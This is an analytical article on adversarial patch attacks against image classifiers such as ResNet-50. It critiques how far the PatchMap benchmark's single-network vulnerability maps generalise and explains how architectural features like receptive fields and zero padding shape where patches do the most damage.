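# What adversarial attacks on a single neural network can and cannot show about vulnerability

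## What does it mean to attack one network and map its weak places?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to a picture that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Much of the research on such attacks uses one pretrained network, often a ResNet-50, a 50-layer design from 2015 that is still a common default in computer vision. Researchers then tend to describe what they find more broadly, as a weakness of images or of vision models. Some of these broader claims may well be true, but to judge them, readers need to know what a researcher attacked when a paper names "ResNet-50", and what a map of the network's weak places records.

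A neural network that classifies images is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in an image's pixels and computes a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is its prediction. Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the network labelled pictures, computes a loss (a number that grows as the score for the right label falls) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, over many passes through the data. The usual dataset is ImageNet, which has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 for validation.

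Most of what the network learns sits before its last layer. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) describes a deep classifier as a linear classifier on top of a learned representation, the activations of the next-to-last layer. Engineers can keep everything up to the representation, called the backbone, and replace the last layer with one trained for X-rays or road signs. The backbone's weaknesses may carry over to the new network.

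### One architecture, many checkpoints

"ResNet-50" refers to an architecture (the layers, how they connect, and how information moves across the image), not to a particular set of weights. One trained set of weights is a checkpoint, and the data, augmentation, objective, schedule and regularisation that produced it make up the training recipe. Two checkpoints with the same architecture can behave very differently.

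Engstrom and colleagues give a clean example. Their standard ResNet-50 comes from ordinary training, which looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

Their robust ResNet-50 comes from adversarial training, which minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause with a small change δ to the pixels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

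The training program attacks each picture, here in seven small steps, and then trains the network on the attacked version. The number ε caps the size of the change. Engstrom and colleagues set it to 3.0, trained on both ImageNet and a simplified version with nine broad animal classes, and then ran a 20-step attack on every checkpoint under the same cap.

| ResNet-50 checkpoint | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
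|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard training | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 57.90% | 35.16% |
| Nine animal classes, standard training | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Nine animal classes, adversarial training | 92.39% | 81.91% |

The ImageNet comparison is not fully controlled, because the standard checkpoint came from the PyTorch library and its training recipe may differ in other ways too. The nine-class comparison is better controlled. Both checkpoints were trained with the same number of epochs, learning rate, schedule and batch size, and the gap under attack is still 77 percentage points. There are also more than two ResNet-50s to choose from. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) lists ten in one table, with clean accuracies from 75.80% down to 56.13%, and another five adversarially trained under a different cap.

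### How information crosses the image

Architectures fall into families based on their basic operation. These differences matter for patch attacks because a patch occupies one place in the input, and its influence has to travel from there to the final prediction.

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters over the image, so each output of a layer depends only on a small neighbourhood of the layer below. The area of the image that can affect a given unit, called its receptive field, grows with depth. Near the end, ResNet-50 averages over all positions.

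A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles, commonly 16 pixels wide, and turns each tile into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, an operation called self-attention uses the content of the tokens to compute how much information each token should take from each of the others. A patch in one corner can therefore affect the opposite corner in the first layer.

Windowed transformers, the best known being the Swin Transformer, also use attention, but each token attends only to tokens in the same small window. The next layer shifts the windows so information can cross the old borders. Distant tokens come to influence each other over several layers, somewhat as in a convolutional network.

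State space models for vision, such as Vision Mamba, process tokens in sequence and update a running summary, called the state, with each one. In a single scan, early tokens receive no information from later ones, so designers usually scan in more than one direction.

### Kinds of attack and how researchers score them

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, sort attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

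The attacker's capabilities distinguish the two kinds of attack that people most often confuse. An adversarial perturbation makes small changes to pixels anywhere in the image, and a norm limits their size. Under an ℓ∞ cap of ε, no pixel may change by more than ε, while an ℓ2 cap, as in the training example above, limits the square root of the summed squared changes. In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker may use any colours inside a small visible square but must leave the rest of the image unchanged. Patches can be printed and stuck on objects, which is a large part of why they matter for security.

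A white-box attacker has full access to the target network's weights, and so can compute the gradient of the loss and use it to change the input in ways that increase the loss. A transfer attacker optimises the attack on another network and then tries it on the target. Carlini and colleagues observe that adversarial examples often transfer, even between networks with different architectures and training sets. They also warn that no attack is strongest on every model, and that the best attack on one may do much worse on another. A score therefore describes how a particular attack performs on a particular network.

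The goal of an attack may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack), and this determines which changed predictions count as successes. Suppose a network classifies 100 photographs correctly, and a patch designed to produce the answer "plate" changes 40 of those predictions, 15 of them to "plate". The untargeted attack success rate (ASR) is 40%, and the targeted ASR is 15%.

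Robust accuracy is the share of *all* test images that the network still gets right under attack, whereas the ASR looks only at images it got right to begin with. If an untargeted attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the two are linked:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

On the ImageNet figures in the table above, this gives an ASR of 99.8% against the standard checkpoint and 39.3% against the adversarially trained one. The second ASR is this low, despite a robust accuracy of only 35.16%, because the checkpoint misclassifies many images even without an attack, and the ASR excludes those images.

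### The vulnerability map

A patch attack depends on what the patch looks like and where it goes. Position takes only two numbers, so a researcher can try every position. This may also work better than a search that follows the gradient. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) shifted and rotated whole images and found that trying every combination on a grid was much more damaging than following the gradient, which tended to get stuck on minor peaks of the loss. The grid search cut the accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 76% to 31%. That figure doesn't apply to patch attacks, because moving an image is different from pasting a patch on it, but the reason for trying every position still holds.

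A vulnerability map is the result of such a sweep. One example is PatchMap, for which Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, laid a grid of 112 × 112 positions over each image and attacked one standard ResNet-50. The value at row *r* and column *c* is the untargeted ASR for a patch at that position:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(r,c) = \frac{1}{N_{\mathrm{cc}}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_{\mathrm{cc}}} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_{i,r,c} \neq y_i\big]$$

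Here N_cc is the number of images that the network classifies correctly without the patch, y_i is the true class of image *i*, and ŷ_{i,r,c} is the prediction with the patch in place. The bracket equals 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise. A map can also record how strongly the patch affects the network, rather than how often it causes errors, by averaging the drop in the network's confidence in the correct class.

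A toy example shows how to fill in the grid. We start with four photographs that the network classifies correctly, of a dog, a cup, a bird and a truck. We paste the same patch at each of nine positions on each photograph, which gives 36 predictions, and record which photographs the network gets wrong at each position.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | bird: 1/4 = 0.25 | dog, bird: 2/4 = 0.50 | none: 0 |
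| Middle | none: 0 | dog, cup, bird: 3/4 = 0.75 | cup: 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Bottom | none: 0 | truck: 1/4 = 0.25 | none: 0 |

The middle of the picture is the hot-spot, with a success rate of 75%. A fifth photograph would not be counted if the network misclassified it even without the patch.

The same 36 predictions also support other headline figures. A patch at a random position succeeds 8 times in 36, or 22% of the time. An attacker who can choose the best position for each photograph succeeds on all four, since every photograph has at least one cell where the patch works. Success rates of 22%, 75% and 100% are therefore all accurate for this one experiment, so it helps to check which kind a paper reports.

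### Three sources of a hot-spot

The formula's notation doesn't show that the prediction ŷ depends on the photograph, the patch (its pattern and size) and the network. N_cc also depends on the network, because different networks classify different clean images correctly. Every cell's value therefore depends on the images, the patch and the network together, and a hot-spot could come from any of them.

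Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle of the image, so a patch there often covers it. If the patch completely hides a bird, the network's failure to find the bird is hardly specific to that network. A plain grey square in the same place would show how much of the damage comes simply from covering the subject.

A map of a network's weak places can partly reflect where the patch was optimised. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) compared patches optimised at random positions with patches optimised at the points of highest or lowest saliency, those that matter most or least to the network's output. Patches generally worked best when tested at positions chosen by the same rule as during optimisation. High-saliency positions gave a slight extra gain, but it was not statistically significant. On this evidence, a patch optimised in the centre of the image might produce a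 hot-spot there.

The position an attack chooses can also depend on the network. *IAP* (2025) helps decide where to place its patch by using Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the regions of an image that contribute most to a given network's score for a class. Grad-CAM may well highlight different regions for another network.

The 0.75 in the toy grid fits all three accounts equally well, so separating them takes further experiments. A researcher can crop the photographs so that the subjects move off-centre, or optimise a fresh patch at random positions, and see whether the hot-spot stays in place. Both tests can be done with a single network. If the hot-spot stays in place in both, the network becomes the more likely source, but finding out whether other networks share the hot-spot requires attacking them too.

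In published replies to their journal's reviewers, Kimhi, Kimhi and Mendelson (2025) explain that they deliberately fixed the images, the network and the patch textures to isolate the effect of placement. They add that hot-spots depend on the informative parts of the object, patch size, architecture and robust training, and that the last two shift the high-impact regions and sometimes weaken them. Fixing the network is a sensible way to compare placement rules, but the resulting map strictly holds only for that network.

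### Two meanings of "universal"

The word "universal" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. In the older sense, a universal patch works on many different images, so the attacker need not design a new one for each. A single network is enough to demonstrate this universality across images. Universality across models is the claim that all or nearly all networks in a stated population share a weakness.

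Neither kind of universality implies the other. A patch could fool one checkpoint on every photograph in ImageNet and have no effect on the next checkpoint. Every network in a population could also be vulnerable to white-box attacks, even if each image and each network needed its own attack. The PatchMap preprint uses "universal" in both senses. Its "Plate" patch is universal in the older sense of working across images, while Kimhi and colleagues use "universal spatial vulnerabilities" for weak positions that carry over from one model to another. Readers could easily take evidence for one kind as evidence for the other.

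### Why researchers use one network anyway

Computing time is the obvious reason to map only one network. The journal version of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) covers 2,000 images, two patches, three patch sizes and 12,544 positions, or 150,528,000 placements for one network. Ten networks would need 1.5 billion. Using all 50,000 validation images and all ten patches in the collection the paper draws on would take about 19 billion placements per network. The replies to reviewers justify the computation as a one-time effort, since later researchers can test their placement rules on the stored maps without running the network again.

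The paper uses only one architecture "to keep the file size manageable". This reason is more persuasive for 19 billion placements than for 150 million. PatchMap stores a class number and a confidence for each placement, six bytes in all, so 150 million placements take up roughly 0.9 gigabytes before compression, and a second network would add about as much again. At 19 billion placements, each network would take up about 113 gigabytes.

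Attacking a shared target also makes results easier to compare. When two teams attack the same checkpoint, a difference in their results cannot be due to the network. Results can be compared across many networks too, if everyone agrees on the attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, does this for small perturbations, and *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on 30 of the leaderboard's ImageNet models, each with a recorded architecture, clean accuracy and accuracy under a standard set of attacks. But these records give one attacked accuracy per model, whereas mapping vulnerability takes thousands of predictions for every image.

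Finally, a weakness in a popular checkpoint is worth knowing about even if no other network has it, because people use that checkpoint. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) concentrates on ResNets because of their "wide spread popularity". Chattopadhyay, Yip and colleagues (2020) give a similar reason for using a convolutional network in *Spatially Correlated Patterns in Adversarial Images*, where they define a "Region of Attack" as the set of pixels that an attack alters beyond a threshold. They remark that any neural network architecture would do. This is true of the method, which needs only an image and its attacked version to mark the region, but a transformer's region might fall in a different part of the picture.

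## What did the PatchMap study find on ResNet-50, and how far does its evidence reach?

Kimhi and colleagues built PatchMap to measure how much a patch's position matters when its pattern stays the same. They posted a preprint in August 2025, and the journal *Mathematics* published a revised version that December. Position matters a great deal on the ResNet-50 they mapped. They also write about vision models more broadly, but with much less evidence.

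Each map comes from the same kind of sweep as in the toy example above, on a much finer grid. The photographs are 224 × 224 pixels, and the patch moves two pixels at a time, without rotation, through 12,544 positions. The ResNet-50 is the standard one from torchvision, PyTorch's image library. The maps cover two patches, "Plate" and "Guitar", at widths of 50, 25 and 10 pixels. Both patches come from *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022), which optimised a set of ten jointly on three other convolutional networks. PatchMap credits the set to a different group in its reference list. Each patch has a target class, but PatchMap counts any wrong answer as a successful attack.

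### The size of the experiment

The journal version gives two incompatible accounts of how many placements Kimhi and colleagues ran. The design section, like the preprint, describes about 19 billion, using all 50,000 validation images and all ten patches. A comparison table that they added during peer review gives the 150 million mentioned earlier, from 2,000 images and two patches.

Kimhi and colleagues almost certainly ran the smaller experiment. They write that they needed only 110 million runs of the network because they processed images in batches and discarded placements that would fall outside the frame. Those steps can't account for a drop from 19 billion, because batching doesn't reduce the number of images and even the largest patch fits entirely inside the picture at 62% of the grid positions. With 2,000 images and two patches, however, discarding the overhanging placements leaves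 about 118 million, close to their figure. The stored files total about 1.5 gigabytes, which also fits 150 million placements much better than 19 billion.

The maps are based on 2,000 photographs and two patches. They still provide a lot of data about placement, and they cover far more positions per image than most attacks use.

### The worst position and a random position

The main results for ResNet-50 are below. The random-position rates come from a separate comparison of placement rules, which has no ResNet-50 figures for the 10-pixel patches.

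| Patch | Width | Share of image area | Images with at least one successful position | Success at a random position | Average confidence drop at the worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50 px | 4.98% | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Plate | 25 px | 1.25% | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Plate | 10 px | 0.20% | 0.69 | – | 0.45 |
| Guitar | 50 px | 4.98% | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Guitar | 25 px | 1.25% | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
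| Guitar | 10 px | 0.20% | 0.71 | – | 0.48 |

The 0.94 for the large Guitar patch means that, for 94% of the photographs ResNet-50 normally gets right, the patch makes it fail in at least one position on the grid. But an attacker who places the patch at random succeeds 32% of the time. To reach 94%, the attacker would have to find a position that works for each photograph, perhaps by testing thousands of positions on the network, and then keep the patch there.

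With so many attempts per image, a patch can succeed somewhere on most images even if each attempt rarely works. If a patch had a one-in-10,000 chance of success at every position, and the 12,544 attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once on 71% of images, the same rate measured for the 10-pixel Guitar patch. Real attempts are not independent, since moving a patch by two pixels changes little, so the measured 0.71 is stronger evidence of the network's vulnerability than this calculation suggests. But it is still a poor guide to how often a small patch works at any given position.

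The two kinds of success rate have a simple mathematical link. Let *f_i* be the share of positions at which the patch fools the network on image *i*. The best-position rate is the share of images with *f_i* above zero, and the random-position rate is the average of *f_i*. Kimhi and colleagues also define a measure in between, ASR_q, the share of images that the patch fools at more than a fraction *q* of positions. At *q* = 0 this is the best-position rate, and the area under the whole curve is the random-position rate:

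$$\int_0^1 \mathrm{ASR}_q \, dq = \frac{1}{N_{\mathrm{cc}}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_{\mathrm{cc}}} f_i$$

Dividing the random rate by the best-position rate gives the average share of positions that work on images where at least one position works. For the 50-pixel Plate patch this is 0.39 / 0.84, or about 46%. For the Guitar patch of the same size it is 34%, and for both patches at 25 pixels it is a little under a quarter. These are estimates, because the two rates may come from different sets of images. Still, they suggest that a large patch usually works across a broad area of these images. Some photographs may be so fragile that the patch works nearly everywhere on them.

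The ratio also helps explain why Guitar fools more images when placed at each image's best position, while Plate, which is less sensitive to position, does better at a random one.

PatchMap's tables omit an important number for ResNet-50, the value at the best single position across all the photographs. This is the peak of the averaged vulnerability map (the 75% in the toy example). Judging by the captions, none of the journal version's ten figures shows that map either.

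This matters for the claim that PatchMap reveals "systematic" hot-spots. If every photograph had its own weak area, and these areas were scattered evenly across the frame, the best-position rate could still be 0.84, but the averaged map would be flat, with about 0.39 in every cell. No position would be weaker than the others across photographs in general. I doubt the real map is flat, given how often photographers centre their subjects, but the published tables don't rule it out. Anyone with the released predictions could settle this by computing the averaged map for ResNet-50.

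The paper does show maps for a few individual photographs, but according to the accompanying text they come from ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Most of the positions where a patch reduces confidence the most lie on the object, though large parts of the object are not among them. Kimhi and colleagues suggest that distinctive parts, such as a dog's head, are especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but PatchMap includes no plain or random patch for comparison, so it can't show how much of the damage comes from simply hiding the head. Pintor and colleagues had used random patches as a control when they tested the original set.

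Kimhi and colleagues write that a 10 × 10 patch covers barely 2% of the image, and they give the same figure in the abstract. The patch actually covers 100 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.2%. A patch covering 2% would be about 32 pixels wide. The mistake makes the finding look weaker than it is, since the patch is a tenth of the size they claim.

The other problem is that the reported confidence drops seem inconsistent. When a reviewer asked for more results on confidence, Kimhi and colleagues added a comparison of placement rules on ResNet-50. In it, the 50-pixel Plate patch lowers confidence by 0.63 at a random position and by 0.69 at a position chosen with their own rule. Both drops are larger than the 0.62 in the table above, which is supposed to be the average drop at the *worst* position. This would be impossible if both tables used the same images and the same definition, so presumably one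 of these differs. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the success rates are the safer evidence.

### The placement rule on other networks

The evidence from other networks comes from a method for choosing where to put the patch without access to the classifier. Kimhi and colleagues run the photograph through DeepLab-v3+, a segmentation network, which estimates whether each pixel belongs to an object or to the background. They then slide a patch-sized square over the result and choose the position where it covers the most "object" in total.

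They compared this guided placement with a random position and with "fixed" placement, the best of four preset offsets from the centre. They ran the comparison on ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and EfficientNet-B1. The journal version adds CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which can classify a photograph by comparing it with the class names. The success rates and gains in percentage points for the 50-pixel Plate patch are as follows.

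| Network | Random | Fixed | Guided | Gain over random | Gain over fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 7 | 14 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 3 | 8 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 6 | 17 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 7 | 14 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 4 | 8 |
| CLIP | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 5.0 | 10.8 |

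In the abstract, Kimhi and colleagues report an improvement of 8 to 13 points over random or fixed placement. In the main text, they give averages of 8 points over random placement and 13 over fixed placement across four ImageNet-trained architectures. For the four networks that remain after excluding CLIP and the adversarially trained network, the average gain over fixed placement is 13 points, as reported, but the average gain over random placement is 6, not 8. The journal table lists an average improvement of 5.2 points for this patch, close to the 5.0 above, and the difference is probably due to rounding.

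The full table has 31 comparisons, covering three patches and two sizes. Guided placement beats random placement by at most 7 points, and by about 4 on average. These gains over random placement are all below the 8 to 13 points in the main text. But when a reviewer asked for a summary of the gains, Kimhi and colleagues added averages and described them as consistent with the main text's figures.

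Fixed placement is a weak baseline. It does worse than a random position in 30 of the 31 comparisons, so much of the gain over it comes from the poor choice of preset positions. One reviewer objected to the weak baselines and asked for a comparison with Grad-CAM, among other methods. Kimhi and colleagues replied that a method without optimisation shouldn't have to compete with methods that optimise, and that Grad-CAM needs the attacked network's weights. The distinction is fair for an attacker without access to those weights. But they estimate that the segmentation step adds about 40% to the running time and Grad-CAM 50–60%, so the comparison would have been feasible.

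The guided rule beats both alternatives in all 31 comparisons, which is hard to attribute to luck even though the tables have no confidence intervals and some gains are only 2 points. Placing a patch on the object seems to work better than placing it at random for every network tested.

### Why a successful rule doesn't show that maps agree

Suppose a photograph has 100 possible positions for a patch, 20 of them on a dog. One network fails when the patch is at any of the ten positions toward the dog's head, and another fails when it is at any of the ten toward the tail. A patch placed at random fools each network 10% of the time, and a patch placed at random on the dog fools each of them 50% of the time. Placing the patch on the dog therefore raises the success rate by 40 percentage points on both networks, even though they have no weak position in common.

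The actual rule is also a rough guide to the weak places on ResNet-50 itself. For the large Plate patch, random placement succeeds on 39% of images, guided placement on 46%, and the best position on 84%. The rule therefore closes about 16% of the gap between random and best placement, and for the large Guitar patch it closes about 6%. Kimhi and colleagues acknowledge that it misses the best position on a significant share of images. Because the rule doesn't capture most of what makes one position worse than another, its success on other networks can't show whether they share the weaknesses it misses.

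The segmentation network may be part of the difficulty. It was trained on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object classes compared with ImageNet's 1,000, so it may well treat many ImageNet subjects as background. Kimhi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the strength of the signal could depend on the segmentation network and its training data.

The set of networks is also narrower than "five architectures" suggests. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is another checkpoint of an architecture already on the list. The four architectures with ordinary ImageNet training are all convolutional. Some versions of CLIP process images with a vision transformer, but others use a modified ResNet, and the experimental setup lists only "Zero-Shot CLIP". EfficientNet-B1 appears with only one patch at one size. ResNet-18 is one of the networks on which Pintor and colleagues optimised the patches, so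 the patches' high success rate of 0.57 against it is unsurprising.

There are signs in the same table that networks respond differently. Shrinking the Plate patch from 50 to 25 pixels cuts the random-position rate from 0.39 to 0.19 on ResNet-50, but only from 0.44 to 0.37 on CLIP. The difference might have to do with how close CLIP's predictions are to a tie before anyone adds a patch, and it isn't direct evidence about the effect of position. But it is a reason to be careful about treating one network's results as typical.

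### Where ResNet-50 entered the design

Kimhi and colleagues also used ResNet-50 to choose the study's patches. Before the main run, they tested ten patches on 50 random images and kept the two with the highest best-position success on that network. Guitar was clearly the highest at 0.94, against an average of 0.81 for the ten. Plate, at 0.84, was only slightly ahead of typewriter at 0.83 and soap dispenser at 0.82, gaps of about one image in 50.

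Choosing strong patches is acceptable in a study of placement, but a patch chosen for its success on ResNet-50 will tend to make that network look more vulnerable than a typical patch would. A pilot on another network might have led to a different pair. One reviewer asked the authors to support their claims of generality by justifying the selection or reporting results for all ten patches. The authors cited the pilot as their justification.

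The pilot's figures of 0.84 and 0.94 also appear in the main results for 50-pixel patches, which should come from 2,000 images. The match could be chance, but a sample of 50 would usually be off by several points, so one table may repeat the other. If the main table repeats the pilot, the study's best-known numbers rest on 50 photographs, and the 0.84 has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

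The two-pixel grid also depends on ResNet-50. In the pilot, Kimhi and colleagues found that moving the patch two pixels at a time gave "identical" results to moving it one pixel at a time, and they attribute this to ResNet-50's first layer, which moves its filters in steps of two pixels. I don't find this convincing, because although moving a patch by two pixels shifts the first layer's response by one step, moving it by one pixel lines it up differently with the filters and produces a new response, so the first layer doesn't make the skipped positions redundant. In their replies to reviewers, Kimhi and colleagues claim only that the coarser grid preserves the spatial trends, which is a safer reading of the pilot.

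A network with a different first layer would need its own check. In a vision transformer with 16-pixel tiles, for instance, the alignment between patch and tiles repeats only every 16 pixels. A two-pixel grid is probably fine enough for such a network, but the ResNet-50 pilot can't confirm it.

The patches themselves also influence the maps. Pintor and colleagues moved each patch around while optimising it, but kept it within 68 pixels of the image's centre, horizontally and vertically, to avoid the borders. A 50-pixel patch can be up to 87 pixels from the centre in each direction and still fit in the frame, so about two in five of its possible positions lie outside the range used in optimisation. If the patch does worse near the edges, its training could be the reason as much as anything about ResNet-50.

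### What the general claims amount to

Kimhi and colleagues call PatchMap an "architecture-agnostic" benchmark. In their replies, they explain a similar term, "model-agnostic", by saying that researchers can use the maps to evaluate any placement strategy under identical conditions. This is true and useful. The segmentation rule is also architecture-agnostic in the ordinary sense, because it uses no information from the network under attack. But the stored outputs come from ResNet-50, so a strategy designed for a transformer could score badly on these maps and still be the best way to attack the transformer.

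Their strongest general claim, made in reply to the reviewer who found the results weak, is that hot-spots and large falls in confidence "persist across architectures and under adversarial training". This could mean that other networks also have some positions where patches do more damage, which is very likely true and is supported by the gains from guided placement. It could also mean that the hot-spots stay in the same places, but the study did not measure that. They told another reviewer that architecture and robust training shift the high-impact regions, which suggests that they don't believe this second reading.

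They defend using a single network on the grounds that holding everything else fixed isolates the effect of placement. Earlier studies often optimised a patch's pattern and position together, which makes it hard to tell how much the position contributed. The defence is a good answer to the reviewer who complained that the dataset lacked standard variations such as rotations and different shapes. But it doesn't show that the maps apply to other networks, because the study held the network constant and so couldn't measure the effect of changing it.

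None of the three reviewers asked for a map of a second network. One, who described the work as essentially a brute-force evaluation of existing patches, was mainly concerned with novelty. Another asked how architecture affects hot-spots and suggested a table comparing benchmarks by, among other things, the number of architectures. The authors added the table, but without a column for architectures. The journal accepted the paper on 25 December, 24 days after submission.

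Kimhi and colleagues describe an experiment that would test the general claim, but they report no results from it. Their evaluation protocol includes a "transfer matrix", which records, for every pair of models, what happens when positions evaluated on one model are tried on the other. Strong results across different models would point to shared weak positions, and weak results to quirks of a particular architecture.

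A basic test on another network would take little compute. For each image, patch and size, researchers could take the worst position on ResNet-50 and try it on the other network. With 2,000 images, two patches and three sizes, that is 12,000 predictions per additional network, compared with 150 million for a full map. If attacks at those positions worked much better than attacks at random ones, that would be evidence that the two networks share weak positions. Finding the weak positions that ResNet-50 lacks would still require a full map of the second network.

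The larger release could supply those maps. According to the August 2025 preprint, a full version with 6.5 billion predictions and several backbones would follow soon. It was still unreleased at the end of December. The journal version describes a planned version 2.0 that will include ViT, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, but reports no results from either. Running ten patches at one size on all 50,000 validation images would take 6.3 billion predictions for a single network, almost the whole planned total, so a release that covers several networks will have to use fewer images, patches or positions for each.

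## How does a network's design shape where it looks vulnerable?

Kimhi and colleagues plan to add a vision transformer and a newer convolutional network to PatchMap, and these may well produce different maps from ResNet-50's, even on the same photographs. Each operation that carries a patch's influence to the output should leave a distinct pattern on the map, such as a weaker border or a regular ripple. Researchers have measured a few of these patterns. For the others, arithmetic on the network's design can predict their shape but not how strong they are in a trained network.

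### Receptive fields

So far, "receptive field" has meant a unit's theoretical receptive field. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) define a smaller, effective receptive field, the part where pixels have a non-negligible impact on the unit. They measure a pixel's impact by the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel.

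The two differ because some pixels have many more routes to the unit than others. Consider a one-dimensional network whose filters are three pixels wide and have all their weights set to 1. After one layer, a unit has one route from each of three pixels. After two layers the numbers of routes are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, and after three they are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. With more layers the counts approach a bell curve. For *n* layers with filters *k* pixels wide, its standard deviation is

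$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

and the theoretical field is *n*(*k* − 1) + 1 pixels wide. Twenty layers of three-pixel filters have a theoretical field of 41 pixels but a σ of only 3.7, so about 95% of the influence comes from the middle 15 pixels. The theoretical width grows in proportion to *n* and σ only with its square root, so the effective share shrinks as the network gets deeper.

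Real networks show a similar gap between theoretical and effective receptive fields. In a street-scene segmentation network with a theoretical field 505 pixels across, Luo and colleagues measured an effective field of about 100 pixels before training and almost 150 after. Training changes the effective field, so it could differ between two checkpoints of the same architecture.

The bell curve is centred on each unit's own position, and the final layer has units at positions all over the image, so the curve doesn't imply that convolutional networks are weakest in the centre of the photograph. For a patch, the relevant count is how many output units each pixel can affect. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses the term "projective field" for the set of units to which a given unit sends its output.

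Suppose the final layer is a 7 × 7 grid, and each unit responds to the 5 × 5 block of image cells around it. A patch in any cell of the central 3 × 3 block affects 25 of the 49 units, while a patch in a corner cell affects nine. A map of the number of units affected by a patch in each cell is therefore flat in the middle and lower toward the edges, and the flat area shrinks as the receptive fields get larger.

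For ResNet-50, the theoretical field predicts almost no pattern. The filter sizes and strides in torchvision's version give a field 427 pixels wide, nearly twice as wide as the 224-pixel image, so almost every pixel can affect every unit in the final grid. Any weakening of attacks toward the border would have to come from the effective field, which depends on the weights. Luo and colleagues traced derivatives back from one central unit and didn't test patches at different positions, so the plateau is still only a prediction for patch attacks.

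### Zero padding and the border

A filter centred on an edge pixel extends past the image. Most convolutional networks fill the gap with zeros, both at the edge of the image and at the edge of each later layer's output. *Mind the Pad* (2020), by Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, shows how the filter then uses some pixels more often than others. A 3 × 3 filter covers a pixel well inside the image nine times, but covers a corner pixel only four times with a one-pixel border of zeros and once without padding. These differences compound from layer to layer.

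They also mapped these differences across whole networks by setting every weight to 1 and counting the paths from each pixel to the output. In VGG-19, an older convolutional network, zero padding produced a map that was flat in the middle and lower near the border, like the plateau above. Without padding, the counts fell across large parts of the image. When mirrored pixels replaced the zeros, the whole map was flat. So the padding rule alone can determine whether the rim appears in the path counts.

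Padding also lets the network detect position. A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, so in principle it responds to a given patch the same way wherever the patch appears, but a row of zeros marks the edge. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested this by freezing pretrained networks and training one small extra layer to draw a left-to-right brightness ramp from their features. On ordinary photographs, the drawn ramp's rank correlation with the true one was 0.93 using features from ResNet-152, 0.74 using features from VGG-16, and 0.01 using the pixels directly. With ResNet-152, the correlation rose to 0.99 on completely black images, so the position information can't have come from the picture.

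*Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that zero padding causes networks to encode position and that a lack of padding prevents this. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that models use between 1% and 3% of their complexity on the signal that padding creates at the image's edge. A network that can detect position could learn to give more weight to features in the middle, where the subject of a training photograph usually is. That would make the centre more vulnerable, but these experiments did not test how position information affects attacks.

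The closest thing to a measured map of the damage padding causes comes from a study of a traffic-light detector, which involved no attacker. Alsallakh and colleagues investigated why the detector found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next, after the light had moved slightly up or down. They pasted a light at many positions and found that the detection score dropped sharply within a horizontal band. In one road scene, a clearly visible light inside the band scored 7%. The band disappeared when they used mirrored padding. Padding can therefore create a blind spot well inside the frame, at least for small objects in a detector. The researchers expect ImageNet classifiers to be less sensitive to the border effect, because the objects they classify are mostly away from the edges.

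ResNets also treat opposite edges of the image differently at the usual input size of 224 pixels. The layers that halve the resolution use the zero padding on the top and left but never reach the padding on the bottom and right. As a result, the seven columns of ResNet-50's final grid are centred on pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192, which leaves 31 pixels to the right of the last centre and none to the left of the first. The rows are spaced the same way from top to bottom. If trained weights don't compensate, the map's peak should sit about 16 pixels up and to the left of the middle.

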